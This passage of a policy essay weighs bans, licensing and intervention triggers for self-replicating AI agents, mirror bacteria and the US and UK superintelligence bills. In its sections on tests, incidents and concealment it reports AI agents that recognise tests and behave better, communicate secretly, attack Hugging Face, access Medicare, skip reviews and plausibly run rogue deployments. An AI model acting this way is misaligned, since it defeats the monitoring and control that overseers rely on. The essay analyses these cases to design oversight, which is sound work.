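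An AI company could not work at this pace. In nine months, Anthropic's models went from rarely succeeding in the Palisade experiments to usually succeeding. The NRC staff took at least four times as long to review one reactor. By the end of a review that long, the company would have abandoned the model it had applied to release, and its competitors abroad might be several generations ahead.

Governments can set deadlines for licensing decisions. A 2025 executive order told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within 18 months on applications to build and run new reactors, and the review body for pathogen research is supposed to take 90 days. The rule for missed deadlines matters most. An understaffed agency will let dangerous devices through if a missed deadline counts as permission, and will stop harmless ones if it counts as refusal. For a device that nobody can recall, it should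 count as refusal, at least from the first replication onwards. The legislature would then have to pay for enough reviewers, and it could refund the builder's fees for every week a decision is late.

Researchers can also be delayed while officials decide what the rules mean, as with the suspended tuberculosis projects. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert quoted by Huxiu, thinks the policy will discourage all infectious disease research. A staged licence can limit this damage if it exempts design work and most sealed experiments.

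High costs also protect established companies from new competitors. An application as expensive as NuScale's would cost the company with $2 billion in annual revenue a quarter of that revenue, and would cost the laboratory with $5 million 100 times its annual revenue. Large companies may therefore support strict licensing to keep out competitors as well as to reduce danger.

The biological evidence is more mixed. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010), Dias and colleagues examined published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 rules. Each published paper came to require roughly two to five times as much research money. But more scientists entered the field, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although the researchers had expected it to. Government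 spending on biodefence rose steeply in those years, which probably explains much of the field's growth and perhaps some of the increase in cost per paper.

This suggests that small institutions can survive licensing if they get help paying for it. Grants provided that help in biology, and shared sealed laboratories could provide it for work on AI agents and engineered microbes. Small builders should not be exempt from the tests, because a laboratory with 20 staff can release a replicator as easily as a company with 20,000.

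## The view that building should be banned

A licence protects the public only if regulators can test whether a device is safe. Supporters of a ban think no such test exists for the most dangerous self-replicating devices. If nobody can show how to keep a device under control, the conditions in a licence are guesses, and an honest official would have to refuse every applicant. With a ban, builders would know this before they had spent billions of dollars and found customers.

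How good would the test have to be? Suppose a device would bring $5 trillion in benefits if its builders could control it and cost $100 trillion if they could not, and the chance that they could not is 10%. Suppose also that the regulator's test passes every controllable device and catches some share of the uncontrollable ones. The expected benefit, before subtracting any losses, is 0.9 × $5 trillion, or $4.5 trillion.

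| Share of uncontrollable devices that the test catches | Expected benefit of licensing | Expected harm of licensing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 trillion | $10 trillion | Ban |
| 50% | $4.5 trillion | $5 trillion | Ban |
| 55% | $4.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | Neither |
| 90% | $4.5 trillion | $1 trillion | Licence |

Two people who agree on the benefits and dangers of a device could still disagree about banning it if only one of them trusts the test. A test in a sealed laboratory may not show what a device would do outside it, and an AI agent may recognise a test and behave better than usual. The only fully realistic test of whether anyone can recall a replicator is to release it.

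Supporters also want the ban passed before the device exists, because punishing the builder after a release would not bring back the copies. Even before a release, a working design can leak, and people whose jobs depend on it will defend it. But legislators who act early must describe something nobody has seen, and they may describe it badly. They may also leave the ban in place after good evidence of safety arrives, since repealing a statute is much harder than granting a licence.

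### Mirror life

Biologists have come closest to agreeing on a ban of this kind, in their case on mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and short stretches of DNA.

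In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages.

Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria partly by using molecules that fit the bacteria's own, and these would probably fit mirror molecules badly. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not copy themselves inside mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could not digest much ordinary food, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form, so the bacteria could probably still grow. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that they would have few natural enemies and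 be impossible to remove from the environment. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. The biological containment that the NIH required after Asilomar works well for a weakened laboratory bacterium, but one surviving mirror cell might be enough to cause a disaster. Also, once one laboratory had shown how to build the organism, another could build it without the safeguards.

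The warning has had some effect. Scientists discussed it at conferences in several countries in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The US funding policy of July 2026 also covers these organisms, but it cannot stop privately funded work.

Scientists still disagree about which steps towards a mirror cell to stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It could make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Ting Zhu's laboratory in China has been working towards one and has already made an enzyme that copies mirror DNA into mirror RNA. A ban on mirror cells alone would leave this work lawful, and extending the ban to every earlier step would stop useful chemistry.

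Scientists can only infer the danger of mirror bacteria, because nobody has one to study. Making one to test whether it is dangerous would create the risk, and people can get most of the expected benefits from mirror molecules without making a living cell. A ban would therefore give up little at present. A similar ban on AI would give up much more, because companies already sell products that it might cover.

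### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. Artificial superintelligence is, roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

The sponsors argue, in part, that developers once promised to stop if they could not keep their systems safe. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes such promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that none has meaningfully acted on them, even after their agents broke into other companies' systems. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, one of whom thinks existential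 catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

The bill's definition changed in the three weeks before its introduction. The 3 September draft of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the draft would arguably have banned GPT-6 Astra.

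Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' release of 23 September, which describes a narrower ban. A superintelligence now has to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition is better, but it leaves open which humans are the standard. The best models may already outdo an average adult at most written tasks, but beating the leading expert in most fields is much harder.

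Most of the bill's immediate effect would come from two other rules. One would make it illegal to develop, deploy, possess or fund a system with even one listed "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to both Reason, a libertarian magazine, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report. Reason reports that the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The HK01 report also mentions evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

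The other rule would pause development of advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. By the usual rule of thumb, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens crosses it at about 83 billion parameters. The pause would therefore apply to many more developers than the handful the state laws cover.

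After the pause, the bill would work much like a licensing law for models it did not ban outright. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and the department would have to approve each model before deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also monitor advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

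Certain decision-makers in companies, and individuals working outside a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for a reckless violation. Staff who do not make decisions would be banned from the industry for ten years, according to HK01. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The federal penalty for making an atomic weapon is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years in prison, but it applies to people who act knowingly.

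The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The state could also seize assets connected with the violation.

Prison deals with the judgment-proof problem better than damages do, because a chief executive may fear it whatever the company is worth. Dissolving the company is less clearly useful. If an agent has already escaped, the company's engineers probably know best how to find the copies, and the government would want them to keep working together until the clean-up was over. A court should at least be able to delay dissolution until then.

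### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, has taken up the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence. Under the bill, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

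This test is about power, and it avoids the question of which humans the machine has to outperform. However, the result depends on the strength of the state as well as the ability of the machine. The same model could count as a superintelligence after a budget cut to the police's computer crime unit and stop counting as one when the funding was restored.

The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor, which the Home Secretary would specify in more detail:

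- Precursor resources are measurable inputs to AI development. The Home Secretary must include computing power. Designated suppliers would record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must include breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, obtaining money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction.
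- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must include automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building other AI systems without a person approving each important stage.

The draft would make it a crime to try to develop a superintelligence, to help someone do so, or to deploy or operate one intentionally. It would also criminalize acting with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. The draft uses "reckless" more broadly than usual, to include people who failed to consider the risk when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped, which would be negligence in most of criminal law.

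An individual could go to prison for life for any of these offences, or for deliberately pursuing automated AI research. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $200 million, and the court could add up to about $274,000 for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the model, its code and its training data destroyed, except for anything needed as evidence or for an investigation.

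Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the company watch, which would make it harder for the company to prepare the model for the test. If one of a company's models was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no law.

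The inspectors' power would not cover premises used mainly as a private home, so they could not use it to visit a lone builder working in a bedroom. Police could still seek a warrant under other laws. ControlAI's draft also contains some errors that would matter in a criminal statute. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring compulsory precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about when the Home Secretary is to review those precautions.

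### Applying the two definitions

The American and British definitions can disagree about the same machine, and self-replication shows why.

| | US bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the authorities |
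| What else it restricts | Systems with any of six characteristics; for now, all development above 10²⁵ operations | Work to improve precursor skills; automated AI research |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Maximum penalty for a company | Dissolution and loss of assets | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, daily fines and destruction of the model |

If an agent no cleverer than a competent hacker spread through hospital and power-station computers faster than anyone could remove it, it might seriously damage British security because the police and intelligence services could not stop it. That would make it a superintelligence under the British draft, even though it would not exceed human ability in most domains and would probably not disempower humanity. The British definition therefore fits dangerous replicators better, since their danger comes more from their numbers than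 from their intelligence.

The company with the network agent would face different problems in the two countries. It is using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the American threshold, so it would have to stop until the new department was ready. The agent's replacement of failed copies might then look like a banned characteristic. If an engineer switches a machine off and the agent reappears on another, the department could reasonably call that evading shutdown. The company would have to prove that the agent stops on every machine when explicitly ordered to.

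In Britain the agent would be lawful as long as it copied itself only to machines it had permission to use and the company took the required precautions against improving the precursor skills. But the company might also train it to attack the company's own network to find weak points. The draft treats work designed to improve independent hacking as helping to develop a superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. An engineer who did this training to protect customers could in theory face life imprisonment, even if the agent never came close to meeting the definition of superintelligence.

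Training the small laboratory's 27-billion-parameter agent took about a third of the American threshold, so the pause would not apply to it. But if the agent could break into servers, it would have a banned characteristic, and the ban on such systems, as reported, does not depend on their size. The ban includes possession, so it could cover someone who keeps a copy on a home computer. Under the British draft, merely keeping the copy would not be a crime, but improving the agent's ability to hack autonomously would be.

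Neither bill would apply to a mirror bacterium or a molecular assembler. A general ban on uncontrollable replicators would need another definition, which could cover devices that copy themselves, find their own supplies and have no proven means of recall.

CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude, a current AI model, leads 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes it, meaning it can complete most of a given task from a general instruction while people supervise. That probably does not make Claude a superintelligence under either definition. Nobody has publicly shown that it could defeat a government, and a prosecutor could not reasonably test this to convince a jury.

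This is presumably why both bills rely so heavily on precursors, which people can measure. Under the British bill, people could be committing a crime if they deliberately set Claude up to work without anyone approving its objectives and methods before each important stage, and if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. The American bill would apply if Claude automates AI research or greatly accelerates it.

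### Whether the American bill bans models already in use

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the American bill would outlaw the models that leading laboratories develop today. He cited the sponsors' warning, in their September release, that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursor characteristics.

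The evaluation group METR has estimated a doubling in the speed of progress for Anthropic's models on some tasks, and he allows that people could dispute whether this counts as greatly accelerating research. But the bill says "automate or greatly accelerate", so automation alone would be enough. Cotra (2026) strengthens his case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she reads METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research.

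The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop such models. When Casar introduced the bill, he said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The department could supervise the removal of a banned capability, so a company might be able to keep a safer version of its model. Tom's Guide likewise concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

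That answer would be coherent, but anyone who gives it accepts most of Schlangen's point. A voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence will probably imagine a future machine, while the bill could make it illegal to keep a model that is already on someone's computer. The words "instead of humans" in Casar's statement also suggest a narrower rule than one against greatly accelerating research. Nobody knows how to remove one ability from a model without affecting others. A model that can no longer break into computers may also be worse at finding the flaws that the computers' owners need to repair.

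The sponsors could keep their aim and fix much of the problem by having the department test models and publish a list of those with a banned characteristic. Holders of a listed model would then have, say, 60 days to delete it or have the capability removed before criminal penalties applied, which would give them fair warning. A rule for developers of new models would still have to apply from the start, because the list cannot include a model that nobody has tested, and developers could otherwise carry on until the department noticed them.

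### A narrower ban

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he called it a priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it.

This idea is attractive because it targets the process that could produce a superintelligence soonest. But the American bill uses the term only once and does not define it, and CityNews reports that companies disagree about its meaning. Some use it for any AI feedback that helps to improve a model, and others only for AI that works towards improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says researchers have used older models to write code for newer ones for years. A ban based on the broad meaning would stop ordinary work throughout the industry, while a company could escape one based on the narrowest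 meaning by having one person approve whatever the AI proposed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI, and notes that people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which no human needs to intervene. The distinction is clear, and a statute would have to make it, but a law that applied only once research was fully automated might come too late.

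The last few tasks that people still do have a large effect on the speed of research. Suppose that AI does some share of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. If AI's share is 26%, research takes 74% as long as before, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it is ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This calculation leaves out the time that experiments take and the machine errors that people have to correct. Still, a law that reserved a tenth of the original work for people would limit the speed-up to about tenfold, however good the machines became.

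The British draft offers a workable middle course. It would ban automated research only when the AI materially influences the objectives, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Its remaining weakness is that a hurried approval could still count. For hacking and the other precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it does not apply that test to the approval of automated research. A skinny bill should copy both the approval rule and the "nominal or perfunctory" test. It could also require the approver to record the reasons for each decision, so that an inspector could tell whether the approver had considered it.

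Even a well-drafted ban on recursive self-improvement would leave much of the danger from self-replication in place. A program that makes exact copies of itself does not design a successor, so the network agent could spread around the world without violating the ban. The ban would mainly delay more capable agents and give people more time to learn how to contain them.

### Prospects in Washington and London

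Both versions of the American bill were still in committee in November and will almost certainly lapse in January. On 4 November, the day after the Democrats won the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a sponsor of the House version, urged her party to make a pause on advanced AI its first priority in the new Congress.

The president is a bigger obstacle than the committees. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have been using the word as a new name for AI in general, but he clearly opposed a pause. If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

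Local votes on data centres are weak evidence of support for a ban. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and local infrastructure, and someone who doesn't want a data centre next door may have no opinion about superintelligence.

Sobel's bill is also unlikely to become law. The British government does not support a ban, and bills from ordinary members of Parliament rarely pass against the government's wishes. The Commons listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. On Fridays when the Commons debates such bills, if time runs out before members reach one, a single objection can stop it from going further that day.

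## When the state should step in

Neither a ban nor a licensing law seems likely to pass soon in Washington or London, so officials may have to deal with a dangerous project without either. Few people in this debate would want the state to let a device escape, but they disagree about how much evidence officials should need before they act. Officials who act on weak evidence will halt many harmless projects, but by the time they have strong evidence, copies of the device may already have escaped.

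An intervention trigger settles this in advance. There are five main kinds.

| Trigger | What people measure | Who measures it | How it can fail | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used | Training operations, spending on computers, purchases of a listed material | The builder; suppliers can confirm it | Better methods need fewer resources | Questions |
| Capability shown in tests | Whether the device can copy itself, break into computers or find supplies | The builder, an auditor or a state laboratory | False alarms; devices that recognise a test | Inspection, then a pause if a second test agrees |
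| Speed of AI-driven research | How fast new models improve, and how much of that is due to AI | The builder, or outsiders who can see its records | Wide margins of error; secret evidence | Inspection, then a pause before the next training run |
| Incident or near miss | An escape or break-in, or a failed attempt | Victims and the builder | Late discovery, late reporting | Questions after a near miss; a pause or shutdown after an escape |
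| Concealment | A device that hides from its monitors, or a builder that hides from officials | Monitoring staff, employees, inspectors | The best-hidden cases leave no sign | An immediate pause for the device; a surprise inspection and seizure for the builder |

### How compute thresholds age

A developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, and the company that rents out the processors can confirm the figure. With a compute threshold, officials therefore learn about a project before the device exists, which rarely happens with the other triggers.

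But engineers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the number of operations needed falls to a tenth in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). If it improves sixfold a year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

| Operations needed to train the same model | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
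| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The small laboratory's 27-billion-parameter agent took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A project of that size could match today's 10²⁶-operation models in 3.1 years at the slower of these rates, or 1.9 years at the faster, while staying far below the American threshold.

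Dollar thresholds become outdated even faster, because computing also gets cheaper. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If the price of a computing operation fell by 30% a year and training efficiency tripled each year, the cost of training a given model would fall by 90% in about 1.6 years. To account for such changes, the bill would have the Homeland Security Secretary update its definitions every year.

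The drawback of lowering a compute threshold every year is that it covers more and more builders, many of whose models will have become less dangerous because defenders will have better models too. A threshold on training compute also does not measure how many copies of a model run at once, and a thousand agents can do things that one cannot. It therefore makes sense to use a compute threshold to decide which builders to question, but not to decide which ones to stop.

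### The false-alarm problem

Tests of what a device can do come closer to measuring the danger. But dangerous projects are probably rare, so even a good test is misleading.

The standard test from the disclosure example catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If only 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100 out of 100,000 projects are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged projects, or about 1.8%, are dangerous.

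Halting a flagged project can still be right. If halting always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile on average when the harm is more than about 57 times the loss from halting (5,085 ÷ 90). If halting works only half the time, the harm has to be more than about 113 times that loss.

This is why the state should start with small measures. An inspection that costs $1 million is worth it if it could avert $57 million of harm, which is a modest accident for a device that copies itself. A month's pause that costs $100 million is worth it only if it could avert about $5.7 billion. For permanently shutting down a project, at a cost of $5 billion in lost benefits, the figure is about $280 billion. A test result that easily justifies an inspection may therefore be far too weak to justify a shutdown.

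A second test helps a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 81 dangerous projects and about 250 safe ones will fail both. About 24% of the projects that fail both are then dangerous, so a halt is justified if a dangerous project would do at least about four times as much harm as the halt costs. But requiring a project to fail both tests raises the share of dangerous projects missed from 10% to 19%.

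The errors may not be independent, though, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the other. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, describes a November 2026 study of 19 tests of models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and 36 tests of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a temptation looked planted. A model that can detect tests of its behaviour could pass any number of them, so the second test should work differently from the first. For instance, inspectors could examine records of what the model did during ordinary work.

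If test results can trigger state intervention, builders have a reason not to test. The law can remove that reason by treating a missing result as a failure.

### How fast the research is going

Some people want the state to monitor how much AI speeds up AI research. If research went twice as fast, the nine months between the two Anthropic models in the Palisade experiments would shrink to four and a half, and annual audits would fall even further behind.

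The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

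METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was that an index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

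Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats from METR. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure. If research doubled in speed and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so officials who watched only compute would have missed it.

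Staff opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In a survey of 349 technical workers listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times.

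Suppose a law allowed officials to pause training once research reached twice its earlier speed. If the law relied on the best estimate, and that estimate was 1.9, they could not act. If it required only a realistic possibility that the speed had doubled, they could, because 2 is well inside the confidence interval. If it required 95% confidence, they would have to wait until the whole interval was above 2, by which time the best estimate might be close to 3. The legislature has to choose a standard of proof as well as a threshold, and the standard may matter more.

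Forecasts would not have helped much to set the number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi also argues that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but extrapolating from a figure that could be 1.3 or 3 gives a very uncertain date. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

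The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. For a speed trigger to work, officials would need at least the access that METR had, at every leading developer and on a regular schedule.

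### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

An incident is much stronger evidence than a test, because the device has actually done something wrong. But intervention triggered by an incident can come late, as two cases from 2026 show. In one, an AI agent gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The other is the Hugging Face breach, for which the dates come mainly from OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it.

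| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent gains access to Medicare | The Australian government does not know |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI has not connected the attack with its own agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | The public knows about the breach, but OpenAI has still not made the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | OpenAI, and within days the public |
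| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish investigations | The public learns how the agents worked together |
| 10 September | The Australian government learns of the Medicare access | The Australian government, 84 days after it happened |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents, close to the ten-day median for intrusions. If it had then waited for the deadline, it would have reported on 23 July under a 72-hour rule and on 4 August under a 15-day rule.

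An incident trigger would have fired on 16 July, when the victim disclosed the breach, but officials would not have known whom to send an order to until 20 July. A compute trigger would probably have fired much earlier, but it would also have fired for every other leading developer, so it would not have drawn attention to this test.

A trigger based on a model's capability would have been more useful. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI had been treating one of its models as having "High" hacking ability since February, as a precaution. If reaching that level had led to an inspection of the company's test environments, inspectors would have had five months to find the weakness.

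The earliest specific warning was the agents' own behaviour. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Because isolated agents should exchange no messages, a concealment trigger could have fired at the first one if someone had been watching for it.

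An even earlier warning may have come in May. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, reports that researchers attributed a flood of more than 2,000 malicious software packages that month to a swarm of OpenAI agents. If the researchers were right and someone had made the connection at the time, officials could have started asking questions two months before the Hugging Face attack.

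The right remedy for the Medicare access depends on when the agent's operator discovered it. If the operator knew in June, the 84-day delay was a failure to report. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 21 June, and a 15-day rule by 3 July. If the operator did not discover the access until September, no reporting deadline would have helped, because deadlines run from discovery. The law would instead have needed to require operators to keep records of what their agents do and review them promptly.

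Near misses can give earlier warning, since they usually outnumber disasters. In *Cyber security*, Miller reports that when his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own AI agents, it found they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software. One had tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. These acts were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. Miller has a commercial interest in the subject, but his examples are plausible, and a law that covers only completed incidents would not apply to any of them.

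Companies will report near misses only if reporting does them little harm. If a near miss led to an automatic 30-day pause, companies would have a strong reason to define the term narrowly or to stop looking for near misses. The state should therefore respond to a reported near miss with questions, and use harsher measures only against a company that hides one.

### When the device or its builder hides something

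Concealment deserves a stronger response than most other signs of danger. It suggests that the device or its builder is working against the people who are supposed to control it. It also makes all the other evidence less reliable, including good test results, which mean little if the model has been hiding its abilities.

A concealment alarm may also produce fewer false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous projects, like the earlier test, but flags only 0.1% of safe ones, because isolated agents have no innocent reason to message each other. If 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous, about 47% of flagged projects would be dangerous, compared with 1.8% for the test. Halting flagged projects would be worthwhile if halting a dangerous one averted losses of at least about twice the cost of a halt.

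Some hidden acts are less clear. An agent that leaves an error out of its report may have summarised badly. The alarm works best for specific acts that the builder has forbidden and can detect, such as making an unauthorised connection, switching off a monitor or copying the weights.

The obvious weakness is that the most successful concealment leaves nothing to detect. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents there could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a reason to (*Progress Report*, 2026). This does not show that any agents had done so, but it does mean that a company's failure to find hidden agents is weak evidence that there are none, unless the company has also tested whether its monitors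 can find agents that people have deliberately hidden.

When a device conceals something, the builder should pause it at once and preserve the records. A pause depends on the builder's cooperation, so officials may have to inspect without warning and seize the computers if the builder is the one concealing something. If a person using a rented server ignores an order, officials could seize the server from the company that rents it out. Seizure should normally require a judge's warrant, and officials should copy the records before they switch anything off, since the records may show where the device has spread.

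### Companies' own thresholds

The leading AI companies already have their own triggers. OpenAI ranks its models' dangerous abilities, and Critical is the highest level. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in hacking. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

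Crossing the highest threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released the model but did not stop the release. That decision may have been sensible, since defenders can also use the model, but the company that made it stood to profit from the release. However, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, at some cost to itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company has a point, because a pause by one developer may just give the lead to a less careful one. But if two companies with this policy are level, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to pause together. A state can order both to pause at the same time, at least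 if both are within its reach.

The companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of speed, while OpenAI's 2025 framework put the Critical level for self-improvement at a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months.

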